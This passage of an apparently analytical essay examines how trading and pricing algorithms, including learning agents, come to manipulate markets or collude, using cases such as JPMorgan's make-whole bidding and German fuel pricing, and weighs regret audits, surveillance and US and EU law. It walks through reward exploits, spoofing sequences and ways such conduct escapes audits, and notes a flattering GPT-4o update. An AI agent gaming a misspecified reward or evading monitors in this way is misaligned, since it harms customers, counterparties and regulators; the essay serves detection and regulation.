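By contrast, a trading unit of the bank JPMorgan made large profits from September 2010 on some old gas-fired power stations in California, even though the plants usually cost more to run than their electricity was worth. The unit's staff in Houston devised the bids that earned these profits. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (FERC, 2013), in which the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved a settlement with the bank, explains how the bids worked.

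California's grid operator buys electricity in two auctions, one the day before it is needed and one on the day itself. If the operator calls on a plant whose market income does not cover the seller's bid, it makes up the difference with a *make-whole payment*. The rules let sellers bid up to twice a plant's estimated costs for its minimum output, the least it can reliably produce while running.

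As a simplified example of how a plant could exploit this, suppose its minimum output in one hour is 100 megawatt-hours (MWh), each MWh costs $45 to produce, and the market price is $30 in both auctions.

1. The plant asks for $9,000 for its minimum output, twice what it costs. It also offers another 150 MWh at minus $30 each, which means it would pay the operator to take them. All 250 MWh together seem to cost $4,500, or $18 each, so the operator's software accepts the offer.
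2. The auction pays every seller the market price, even those who asked for less. The plant receives 250 × $30 = $7,500.
3. On the day, the plant buys back the extra 150 MWh for $4,500 and produces only its minimum. It has $3,000 of market income left and $4,500 of costs, a loss of $1,500.
4. The operator then pays the $9,000 that the plant asked for. It should deduct the $3,000 of market income, but under the formula in force at the time it did not do so if the plant had bought back all of the extra output. The plant makes $7,500.

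The real figures have the same shape. They leave out the rent that the unit paid for the plants.

| | One plant, 22 September 2010 | Two plants, September 2010 to March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Market income | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 | −$7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

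The grid operator's payment formula acted as a badly specified reward. It was meant to protect plants that bid in good faith, but it paid the most to a plant that bid in order to collect the payment.

The traders also found the strategy in a way that resembles reinforcement learning. For the first eight months of 2010 they tried various bids and lost money. Each day the operator reported which bids it had accepted and at what price. The traders later set their buy-back bids at about 120% of the previous day's price. Higher bids would have bought the electricity back more reliably but could have reduced the make-whole payments. A program rewarded for profit would have received the same feedback and could plausibly have arrived at similar bids without any concept of deceiving the operator. However, this is an inference about software from human behaviour, and FERC's enforcement staff concluded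 that the traders knew what they were doing and intended it.

The unit used 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, and an internal spreadsheet included an estimate that profits could reach $1.5–2.0 billion by 2018 if bids of this kind kept succeeding. No one calculated the best possible bids, so the evidence shows that the conduct was very profitable but not whether it was the best policy.

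Many of the bids by JPMorgan's unit stayed within the market's price limits, but the enforcement staff found that the unit broke a rule in the Midwest by stating that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours at a time, when the true minimum was four. The unit paid a $285 million penalty and gave up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

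### Two disputes about what counts as harm

The payments in California fairly clearly bought nothing of value. In two other cases, people disagree about whether the profitable conduct did any harm.

The first case concerns DRW, a US trading firm, and its head, Don Wilson. They traded a futures contract tied to interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Every day the exchange set a settlement price, which determined how much one side of each contract owed the other. According to JD Supra, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, accused DRW of placing bids over seven months in 2011 to influence that price.

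Judge Richard Sullivan rejected the charge in November 2018, although both sides agreed that DRW knew its bids would raise the settlement price (Skadden, 2018). According to the National Law Review, DRW argued that its bids brought the price closer to the contract's true value. The futures contract required daily cash settlement of gains and losses, and ordinary swaps generally did not.

Daily payments can make a contract more valuable. Suppose a trader receives $1 million when interest rates rise to 4% and pays $1 million when they fall to 2%. The trader can invest the money received at 4%, earning $40,000 a year, and borrow the money owed at 2%, paying $20,000 a year. A contract with this feature should therefore cost more than one without it. The judge agreed that the two kinds of contract were not equivalent and wrote that it is "not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties" (quoted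 by Nikolova in *NY Court dashes CFTC market manipulation claims against DRW Investments, Donald Wilson*).

Goelman, in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation*, stresses that Wilson admitted trying to move the price and succeeded. But moving a price does harm only if the price ends up further from where it should be. If a learning program had placed the same bids, an investigator who measured only their effect on the price would have classed the program with the manipulative market maker. To calculate the objective gap, the investigator would also need to know what the contract was worth.

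The second dispute, between the trading firm Jane Street and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), is still going on. In July 2025 SEBI accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) reports that the allegations cover 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which options expired. An option on an index pays out according to the level of the index, so a trader with enough options can profit by moving the index, even if the trades that move it lose money.

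According to Asianet Newsable's summary, SEBI alleges that Jane Street took large positions in the bank shares early in the day, lost money on them, and gained substantially from options on the index. The simulated benchmark manipulator described earlier made its money in the same way. But SEBI accuses Jane Street of orchestrating the strategy, and does not allege that software discovered it. SEBI put the unlawful gains at $570 million, about 13% of the $4.3 billion that, according to Fortune (2025), the firm made from trading in India in a little over two years.

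A loss on shares combined with a gain on options does not prove manipulation, because a trader who buys shares to hedge an options position will also lose on one when the other gains. Identifying manipulation requires checking whether the share purchases moved the index and whether they made sense apart from that effect.

Jane Street denies the charge, claiming that surveillance by the National Stock Exchange and by SEBI itself had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). According to Business Standard, the firm also says that an internal SEBI report was inconclusive about more than 90% of the stretches of trading it examined, and that SEBI told the exchange to replace its objective criteria with a method more likely to support the accusation.

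SEBI lifted its trading ban on Jane Street after the firm deposited the disputed money. Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal and asked for order logs and details of who had traded with it. In October 2026 SEBI argued that the firm already had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the request (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). That decision will not settle whether the firm manipulated the index.

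### Petrol stations that probably used learning software

The best field evidence about adaptive software comes from petrol stations in Germany, which must report every price change to a public authority as it happens. Pricing software that learns from its results became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) compared stations' prices from 2016 to 2018 to find out how the software affected competition.

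The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station behaved. According to Clark and Ershov (2023) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the final version of the study used four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

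Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, and it presumably does not base that decision on conditions at any one station.

Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and its wholesale cost, by roughly 15% on average, and by much more for stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), reports that margins did not rise if only some stations adopted. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand or tracking wholesale prices,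 a single adopter should have benefited too.

The 2021 version used three measures of behaviour instead of four and found a smaller average increase, of about 9%, but the pattern was similar. It also shows how margins changed over time in markets with two stations, where the average margin without the software was 8.4 cents per litre.

| Time since adoption | Change if one station adopted | Change if both adopted |
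|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 7 to 12 months | 0.1 cents | 1.2 cents |
| More than a year | −0.1 cents | 3.9 cents |

Only the last figure in the right-hand column is clearly different from zero by the usual 95% standard, so the researchers conclude that margins took about a year to rise. That delay is less certain than their conclusion suggests, because the uncertainty range for the 3.9-cent figure, about 0.4 to 7.4 cents, overlaps with the ranges for the earlier periods. Margins may have risen steadily from the start. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

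### Strategy or error at the pump

Assad and colleagues think the software learned not to compete. When both stations had adopted it, each was 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with its own cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. A station has little to gain from cutting its price if it expects its rival to match the cut within minutes.

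They consider the alternative that the software had failed to learn to compete. They argue that margins would then have been high at first and might have fallen as the software improved. This argument would be stronger if the software had started from arbitrary estimates, as the algorithms in many laboratory experiments do. But Clark and Ershov explain that such software first trains on past prices and sales, which in this market came from people competing with one another. Software that was failing to learn could therefore start near the competitive price and raise prices later, as its estimates for low prices went out of date.

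The quick response to price cuts is better evidence of strategy, because an algorithm that ignores its rival's price could not produce it. But a programmer can write a rule that matches price cuts, and the researchers could not see what kind of algorithm each station used or whether staff overrode it. They also did not know whether competing stations had bought the same product. If so, the supplier's software might have coordinated their prices.

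The researchers had data on prices, but they would need the software itself, or at least each station's sales, to check for a learning error as the laboratory experiments did. Adoption probably made petrol more expensive, but the researchers could not tell from prices alone whether any station could have earned more by charging less.

The software may also have helped some customers. In the 2021 version, stations with no competitor in their postcode did not raise their average price after adopting it, and their highest prices fell by about 1.2 cents per litre.

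### What firms switch off and what they keep

Firms watch their profits more closely than the harm they do to others, so they will probably stop a program that loses money and keep one that makes money, even if both are harmful.

How long each program runs would affect how much of each kind of harm a market suffers. Suppose ten programs a year develop a fault that loses money, and each runs for one day before its owner stops it. Only one program a year finds a harmful strategy that makes money, but it runs for 180 days. Faults are ten times as frequent, yet over the year the market has 10 days of faulty trading and 180 days of the profitable strategy.

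JPMorgan's bids allow the fairest test, because the same unit tried both profitable and unprofitable strategies. On 17 February 2011 it offered a Midwest plant's electricity at around $10 in one hour and up to $178 in the next, a pattern that could have earned make-whole payments for the expensive hours. The grid operator's system blocked the payments, and the unit lost $139,000. FERC's order lists this strategy for that day only. The profitable strategy in California ran for six months and ended in the month the grid operator there asked FERC to change the payment rules. The unit began ten of its 12 strategies after the investigation started.

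Profitable strategies did not always last. Another California strategy, which collected $999 per MWh when the grid operator had to call on the plants manually, lasted only nine days. Operators in California and the Midwest asked for five rule changes in response to the unit's bidding, so much of the pressure to stop came from outsiders, whereas in other cases it came from losses.

Knight's 45 minutes also fit the pattern, but they are weaker evidence for it because the fault cost the firm about $10 million a minute. A program that lost a few thousand dollars a day might have gone unnoticed for months. Firms are also less thorough about errors that have not yet become expensive. Power Peg had been defective since 2005 but cost nothing until somebody switched it on. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight corrected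 that system, but the SEC found that it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

DRW's bids continued for seven months, and a court found nothing unlawful in them. Firms keep a strategy because it is profitable, whether or not it does harm, so the fact that a strategy has lasted is little help in judging whether it is harmful.

The petrol stations suggest that owners keep an algorithm if they gain from it, whether or not it optimised well. If the stations' software overcharged by mistake, it still raised margins, so the owners had no reason to replace it. An optimisation failure that raises profits can therefore last as long as a harmful best policy. Conversely, a policy can score well on its stated objective and still damage something the firm values, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o.

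The public record is a poor guide to the size of this effect. Firms can quietly fix small failures, so mostly the spectacular ones become known. Profitable schemes usually come to light only when somebody has a reason to look, so the record omits those nobody has noticed, some of which may still be running. For example, SEBI first analysed Jane Street's trades after media reports of a lawsuit over the firm's strategies, according to *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), which NSE circulated.

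## Detecting the two kinds: tests, surveillance and their limits

Market records show what a program traded but seldom why. An investigator who has the program and a simulator can change one thing at a time and see how the program's behaviour changes. Such tests can distinguish a harmful best policy from a failure to optimise, though any of these tests can give the wrong answer. Ordinary surveillance provides much less evidence for telling the two apart.

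### Tests on a finished algorithm

The table gives the simplest reading of five tests, most of which researchers have used in the experiments described earlier.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Sign of a harmful best policy | Sign of failed optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the policy with a computed optimum | The objective and an accurate model of the market | The optimum does the same harm | The optimum is harmless and scores higher |
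| Train for longer or explore more | The training code and a simulator | The harm persists or grows | The harm fades |
| Retrain where other traders cannot react to the agent | The training code and a simulator with adjustable reactions | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues |
| Change the reward slightly and retrain | The training code, a simulator and a prediction of when the best policy changes | The behaviour changes where predicted | The behaviour changes elsewhere or not at all |
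| Force a deviation and watch the response | Working copies of all the algorithms in the market | The response makes the deviation unprofitable | The deviation pays |

The most direct test is to compare the learner with a computed optimum. The investigator has to check both how far the learner falls short of the optimum and whether the optimum also manipulates. The learner that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained fell well short of the best strategy they could find, but that strategy was manipulative too, so better training would have produced more profitable manipulation. When several algorithms learn together, the investigator can compute only one algorithm's best response to the others.

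Longer training can mislead investigators about whether harm comes from the best policy or from failed optimisation. The erratic market maker described earlier learned honest quoting first and spoofing later. An investigator who stopped at the honest stage would diagnose a learning error and might recommend more training. Conversely, sellers that have stopped experimenting can keep a mistaken high price forever, so persistent harm does not prove that the objective rewards it. More exploration would expose that mistake, but with several learners it also adds noise, which can break up genuine collusion.

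To test the effect of an agent's influence on the market, the investigator should normally retrain the agent without that influence, as Mizuta did when comparing a responsive market with a backtest. An agent that has already been trained may keep placing the same orders after they stop working. If retraining is impossible, the investigator can check whether the agent's profit disappears when its influence is removed. But an honest market maker's profit also depends on other traders' responses. In the order-book model, a more precise test would let traders accept the agent's quotes as usual but stop its large orders from shifting the balance of buy and sell orders.

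Changing the reward is most informative when theory predicts the result. In the two-step spoofing example, a large buy order followed by a sale was the best plan when α, the aversion to inventory risk, was between about 0.006h and 0.037h, where h is half the spread. If the investigator raises α to 0.05h and retrains, a good optimiser will sell first. An agent that places large orders because of faulty estimates need not change its behaviour at the same point. The investigator should move α well past the cutoff, because close to it two plans earn almost the same reward and even a good learner may choose either. The training should also be repeated with different random seeds.

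A test that forces a deviation, such as the price cut that Calvano and colleagues imposed on their sellers, needs no retraining. If the rival's response makes the cut unprofitable, the high price was probably not a mistake. If the cut is profitable, it is less safe to conclude that the high price was a mistake.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

High prices can have causes other than genuine and spurious collusion. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that they can arise without threats or mistakes. In their model, one seller adopts a learning algorithm that, over time, earns about as much as the seller would have earned by always charging the best single price against the same rival prices. The other seller then chooses a policy that earns well against that algorithm. It can do this by drawing its prices at random from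 a fixed distribution, without reacting to the learner.

Suppose units cost nothing to make, and each period one customer buys from the cheaper seller, paying up to $10. The second seller tosses a coin each period and charges either $4.90 or $10. If the learner charges $4.89, it always gets the customer and earns $4.89. If it charges $9.99, it gets the customer half the time and earns about $5 on average, so it settles on $9.99. The customer then pays about $7.45 on average, and the second seller earns an average of $2.45. If the second seller always charged the same price, the learner would undercut it and leave it with almost nothing.

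Neither seller punishes the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that certain pairs of policies like these form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithm, provided the learner meets a stricter standard of regret. The prices their theorems guarantee are low, but their numerical results suggest customers pay at least about 74% of the monopoly price. An investigator who looked only for punishment would find none and might wrongly conclude that the sellers had failed to optimise.

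### How a regret audit works

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed an audit that uses data a pricing algorithm records while setting real prices, and needs neither the algorithm's code nor a simulator. They argue that the code of a deep neural network reveals little about how it will behave. Tests with simulated inputs cover only a small part of the inputs the algorithm may receive in use, and a program may behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

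The audit measures *calibrated regret*, also known as swap regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those same periods, with the rivals' prices unchanged. If σ(p) is the replacement for price p, then

regret = average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p], using the best possible σ

A seller counts as competitive if its regret shrinks towards zero as it learns.

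In the earlier market, two sellers pay $2 per unit, charge either $8 or $7, and share ten customers. If both charge $8, each earns $30. Either could have earned $50 by charging $7, so its regret is $20 per period. If both charge $7, each earns $25 and would have earned nothing at $8, so its regret is zero.

The auditor cannot see how much a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge, so the seller must choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If it charges $7 in a random 10% of periods, the auditor can count each sale at $7 ten times to estimate average demand at that price.

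This can take a lot of data. In the two-price market, the seller's regret is $2 per customer. Suppose the auditor wants to pass sellers with regret of up to $1 per customer and fail those with $2 or more, with a 5% chance of error. If the seller uses each price at least 10% of the time, the theorem guarantees this accuracy after about 314,000 periods, or six years at one price change every ten minutes. Less data may be enough in practice, but the method suits markets with very frequent sales.

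Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the requirement that sellers try every price. The auditor assumes that raising a price never increases sales, and assigns each untried price the highest sales consistent with that assumption and the data. A seller that explores too little to show it isn't colluding therefore tends to fail the audit.

### What passing and failing mean

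The auditor may not know a seller's costs, so the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. In the two-price market, a seller with unit cost c that charges $8 alongside its rival has a regret of

10 × (7 − c) − 5 × (8 − c) = 30 − 5c

This is $20 at the true cost of $2 but zero at a cost of $6. If the auditor considers $6 plausible, the seller passes.

Hartline and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a simulation of two Q-learning sellers. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor accepted 0.3. They conclude that an auditor may have to investigate which costs are reasonable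 in that market.

Failing the audit does not show whether high prices come from genuine or spurious collusion. A patient seller that charges $8 to avoid a price war has a regret of $20, and so does one that charges $8 because its estimate for $7 is out of date. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) presents the audit's breadth as useful, because it lets a regulator detect both collusive strategies and statistical mistakes.

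The audit also flags the seller that tossed a coin. Whether it charged $4.90 or $10, it would have earned more in that period by charging $9.98, so its regret is about $7.53. The learner's regret is close to zero. Hartline and colleagues noted in 2025 that their audit would flag the manipulating seller in the work of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. Their 2024 paper treats persistent regret as a mistake in optimisation, but that description doesn't fit here. If the seller always charged $9.98, the learner would soon undercut it. The seller's regret is high because the audit holds the learner's prices fixed, while the seller's policy works by changing them.

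A seller can also fail because its algorithm optimises badly, even if it neither colludes nor overcharges. Hartline and colleagues accept this but think a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use such an algorithm.

### Whether a manipulator could pass

One property Hartline, Long and Zhang wanted from their definition was that "optimizing is not collusion". They designed their audit to find sellers that are not best responding to their market. An agent that exploits passive counterparties, such as traders who always follow the order book, may be best responding and so pass the audit.

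They do not apply the audit to order books, but the two-step spoofing example suggests that a spoofer could have zero regret. The basic regret measure assumes that an action affects profit only in the period when the agent takes it. With α at 0.02h, the large buy order in the sell-heavy book is worth about 0.48h in that step, the same as a small buy and more than the 0.39h from a sell order. In the buy-heavy book that follows, selling is worth about 0.49h and buying about 0.27h. The spoofer's regret is zero because no replacement would improve either step.

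Other manipulators would fail a regret test. A trader that overpays for shares to raise a benchmark loses money on each purchase, so its trades have high regret unless the auditor also counts the gains it makes elsewhere. An auditor using this measure could therefore classify one successful manipulator as competitive and another as incompetent.

*Policy regret* is a better measure for an agent that influences others, because it includes how they would have responded to a different policy. But a successful manipulator would have low policy regret, since it profits from those responses. Hartline and colleagues regard pricing algorithms that minimise policy regret as problematic because they may settle on collusive outcomes. Low regret of either kind is evidence of good optimisation, but an auditor still has to find out whether the behaviour is harmful.

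### Harm that appears only when agents are compared

Some harm is invisible in any one agent's records. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid $8 or $10 with equal probability, and the winner pays its own bid. If they choose independently, at least one bids $10 three-quarters of the time, and the seller receives $9.50 on average. If their bids always match, the seller's average falls to $9. Each bidder's own record of bids looks the same in both cases.

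Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test that uses only one bidder's history cannot detect this conduct, however much data it has, if whatever links the bids changes independently from round to round. Such a test flags the matched bidders exactly as often as it falsely flags independent ones. The bidders need not communicate. In an experiment with 20 language models, bids from two copies of the same model with different prompts were slightly correlated (0.053 after allowing for the public information about each order), while bids from different models had almost no correlation.

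Regret audits may not help here either. Matched bidding leaves some regret, because each bidder could use the shared pattern more profitably. But in simulations, Xu and colleagues found that this regret was no higher than that of independent bidders with the same amount of unexplained variation in their bids. They have not proved this in general.

Comparing bidders works better in principle, and in simulations it reliably exposed the matched bids, but it is harder in real markets. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Bidders were already so strongly correlated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. The correlation between copies of a language model was far below that threshold, although the two markets differ.

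Dependence between algorithms is also a poor sign of wrongdoing because ordinary learning can create it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give an example with three actions. The first earns ½ per round for 50 rounds and then −1, the second earns −1 and then 1, and the third always earns nothing. No fixed action makes a profit over 100 rounds, but a learner with no swap regret earns at least 25 by adapting to the change, which makes its choices informative about its surroundings. They also prove that, for a broad class of algorithms, two learners can create such information between themselves in some games. These are worst-case games, so the result does not show how often this happens in real markets, but it does mean that investigators cannot treat every exchange of information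 between algorithms as collusion.

### Why surveillance misses manipulation that works

A firm's own checks are poorly suited to catching a harmful best policy. Rising profit looks like successful training, and loss limits do not stop a program that is making money. A backtest that shows no manipulation is little reassurance either, because it replays fixed prices, so manipulation that works by moving prices earns nothing in it.

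Checks on individual orders miss manipulation because each order may be lawful by itself. In Byrd's example of eight actions, a trader buys shares, places three bids just below the best price, sells the shares and cancels the three bids. The bids create apparent demand just before the sale, which suggests spoofing. If the trader sells before placing two of the bids, the same eight actions no longer suggest spoofing.

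An analyst can recognise the sequence only by knowing that one trader placed all the orders. Public market data do not show this because they are anonymous and aggregated. Byrd cites two studies that show how much this information matters. In one, a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump and dump but not spoofing. In the other, private data from a Brazilian brokerage included a consistent anonymous identifier for each trader, and a decision tree could identify likely spoofing.

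Even with better data, a designer who penalises an agent only when a detector fires still rewards profitable conduct that the detector misses.

Cartea and colleagues add that the sequences their model predicts are simple to describe but may be hard to find. The same share often trades on several exchanges, so a large order on one may support a sale on another, and then neither exchange's records contain the whole sequence. Market makers can also exploit one another's large orders, so a complete spoof may not appear in any single trader's record.

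They suggest that spoofing leaves a trace in the volatility of the *microprice*, an average of the best bid and ask weighted by the volume at each. In the usual version, more volume at the best bid moves it towards the ask. Suppose the best bid is $100.00 and the best ask is $100.02, with 100 shares at each, so the microprice is $100.01. A new order to buy 800 shares at the best bid raises it to $100.018, and cancelling the order returns it to $100.01. The more often this happens, the more volatile the microprice becomes, even if nobody trades.

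But the microprice also moves with news and ordinary trading. To measure the extra volatility, an investigator needs to know how volatile the microprice would have been without spoofing, and Cartea and colleagues say it is unclear how to establish this. If algorithms have been spoofing for months, recent data already includes the effects and isn't a clean baseline. Comparing volatility before and after a firm switches off its program might help, but only once the investigator suspects that firm.

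### Foreseeing harm and noticing it

Analysts can sometimes predict harmful best policies before anyone builds the algorithm. The main conditions in Cartea and colleagues' spoofing theorem depend on how often orders fill in different states of the book. An exchange could check these conditions regularly without seeing any firm's software, and Cartea and colleagues propose using their results to identify order books where spoofing is likely. The theory also predicts which sequences to look for. Analysts can't forecast learning errors this way, because those errors depend on the details of each algorithm.

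Even for harmful best policies, an analyst can predict only the manipulation that the market model allows. A model of the order book alone would not predict that a trader might influence prices through social media. Predictions are also less reliable when several agents learn at once. Cartea and colleagues say that the most suitable kind of equilibrium for their two learning market makers is beyond the scope of their paper, so their theorem for a single trader does not determine what two will do. Prediction works best when one learner faces traders whose reactions are stable and well measured.

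Once the harm has begun, it is usually easier to notice if the algorithm has failed, because the firm's own accounts show the losses. If the harm comes from the best policy, the accounts show income instead, and the victims may see only slightly worse prices.

Learning errors that raise profits are hard to foresee and to notice. Regret audits are particularly useful for detecting them because they can show that a price cut would have been profitable, even when nobody in the market has tried one for long enough to find out.

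## Regulating manipulation that no one intended

Once investigators have shown that an agent manipulates a market, they still have to show that somebody broke the law. Suppose a firm gives a learning agent the objective from the order-book model, trading profit less a penalty for holding inventory. The agent learns to post a large buy order when it has shares to sell, and then sells to the buyers the order attracts. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody at the firm has noticed. In the European Union, the firm has probably still broken the law. In the United States, whether it has depends on what the agent trades and which rule the authorities use, and the best-known ban probably does not cover this conduct.

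### Intent to cancel

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing, which is placing an order while intending to cancel it before it can trade, illegal in US futures and swaps markets. Under the CFTC's guidance on the Act, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the offence requires a degree of intent "beyond recklessness", so a trader who places misleading orders accidentally, carelessly or even recklessly has not committed it.

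The same part of the Act bans two other practices, and intent matters less for both. Paying more than the lowest available offer is generally an offence whatever the trader intended. Disrupting trading in the closing period, when an exchange works out its settlement price, is an offence if the trader was at least reckless. Orders that never trade can also count as disruption, because they may send false signals. The CFTC treats conduct as reckless if it falls so far short of ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm might meet that standard if its staff had seen the agent's odd orders and ignored them. If the firm never thought about spoofing, it was probably negligent at most, which is not enough for an offence.

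The definition would fit badly even if a court treated the agent's own preferences as the firm's intent. In the order-book model, the market maker cancels every limit order, honest or misleading, that has not traded by the next step, so a cancellation does not by itself show that the order was a spoof. The market maker may also prefer its large order to trade, depending on the stock and how averse it is to risk. The same program could therefore meet the definition in one market but not in another. In their 2024 slides, Cartea and colleagues say that the Act's narrow focus misses other forms of manipulation through quotes.

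The CFTC infers intent from the circumstances, including a trader's pattern of orders and how they fill. This is reasonable for a human trader, since someone who cancels large orders just after selling, hundreds of times a day, almost certainly knows why. But a learned policy can produce the same pattern without anyone knowing, and in that case a court that drew the usual inference would find an intent that nobody had.

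### Purpose

US securities law has a different test, based on purpose. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes it illegal to carry out a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading in a security, or moves its price, "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others".

This describes the agent well in one respect, because in the model a large buy order is worth more than a small one only because it induces other people to buy. If "purpose" meant the reason a behaviour earns reward, an investigator could show the agent's purpose by comparing the two orders.

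But the law applies to persons, and one of them must have had the purpose. The firm's purpose was to make money by trading. The section also covers transactions, and a large order that never trades is not obviously a transaction, although the sale that follows it is.

Victims who sue under the section must also show that the defendant took part "willfully". They must sue within a year of discovering the facts and within three years of the violation. Successful manipulation is hard to notice, so an agent could continue manipulating until its first victims can no longer sue.

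### Effects

EU law depends much less on anyone's state of mind. Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation to include any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and expressly covers orders from algorithmic trading strategies. The agent's large order gives a false signal about demand, so the firm has probably manipulated the market even though nobody there intended to.

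The firm has a defence only if it can show both that it had legitimate reasons and that its conduct followed an accepted market practice. Under Article 13 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), a national authority must have accepted the practice for that market. The authority considers whether the practice is transparent, helps liquidity and protects the interplay of supply and demand. It would be unlikely to accept a practice of placing orders that mislead people about demand.

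Knowledge matters more for some other kinds of manipulation. Spreading false information through the media counts as manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A firm whose agent posted invented news, like the simulated trader that used social media, could be liable for failing to check. The same standard applies to supplying false figures for a benchmark, but Article 12 also covers "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", without mentioning knowledge. That seems to cover the simulated benchmark manipulator.

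Article 12 can also apply to failed optimisation, because it covers orders that disrupt a trading system or make genuine orders harder to identify. The erratic market maker might therefore break the same law as the manipulative one, and a regulator could act without first working out which kind of harm it was dealing with.

An annex to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* lists indicators of manipulation that authorities and firms must take into account, but an indicator does not necessarily amount to manipulation by itself. Punishing individuals is also harder than punishing the firm. Article 12 extends, in accordance with national law, to people who take part in the decision to carry out the activity, but the manager who approved the agent decided to run it, not to spoof. A separate EU directive requires countries to criminalise only serious manipulation committed intentionally,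 so the problem of intent returns for criminal charges.

### A rule about a pattern of orders

The contrast between US intent and EU effects is less sharp than it first looks, because US brokers also answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. FINRA's *Disruptive Quoting and Trading Activity* (2017) describes a rule with no express intent element. The rule took effect in December 2016 and prohibits a frequent pattern with four parts:

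1. a trader places several limit orders to buy, or several to sell, at different prices;
2. supply and demand for the security then shift;
3. the trader places one or more orders in the opposite direction, and they trade;
4. the trader cancels the first set of orders.

A program that does this often enough breaks the rule, whatever its designer wanted. But the agent from the order-book model might not break it, because it posts one large order at one price and the rule covers only several orders at different prices. If its designer penalised only the four-part pattern, the agent could keep spoofing with single orders. The general laws against manipulation would still apply, but they would raise the questions of intent and purpose again.

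The rule is broad in other respects. According to FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, the order of events does not normally matter, and the parts of the pattern can take place on different exchanges. This breadth helps catch a spoof that uses a large order on one exchange to support a sale on another, but it also increases the risk of catching honest traders. In Byrd's example of eight actions, the sequence separated a likely spoof from ordinary trading.

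FINRA can also act quickly against this pattern by seeking a permanent order to stop it, whereas an ordinary case can take several years. A hearing should normally follow within 15 days, and the panel must decide within ten days of receiving the transcript. FINRA expects to use the procedure only in extreme cases, after failing to resolve the matter with the firm. Speed matters when the policy is profitable, because its owner has no financial reason to switch it off. The order does not make a replacement agent safe, because the firm could train it on the same objective.

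### Agreement

Competition law has a different gap. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices. Neither provision applies to a single agent that spoofs, because it has no agreement with anyone.

They are also hard to apply to agents that learn to coordinate without communicating, as the sellers trained by Calvano and colleagues did and the two simulated market makers may have done. If two firms bought such agents separately and neither knew what the other was using, an agreement would be difficult to find. Genuine and spurious collusion would be equally lawful, even though customers would overpay in both cases.

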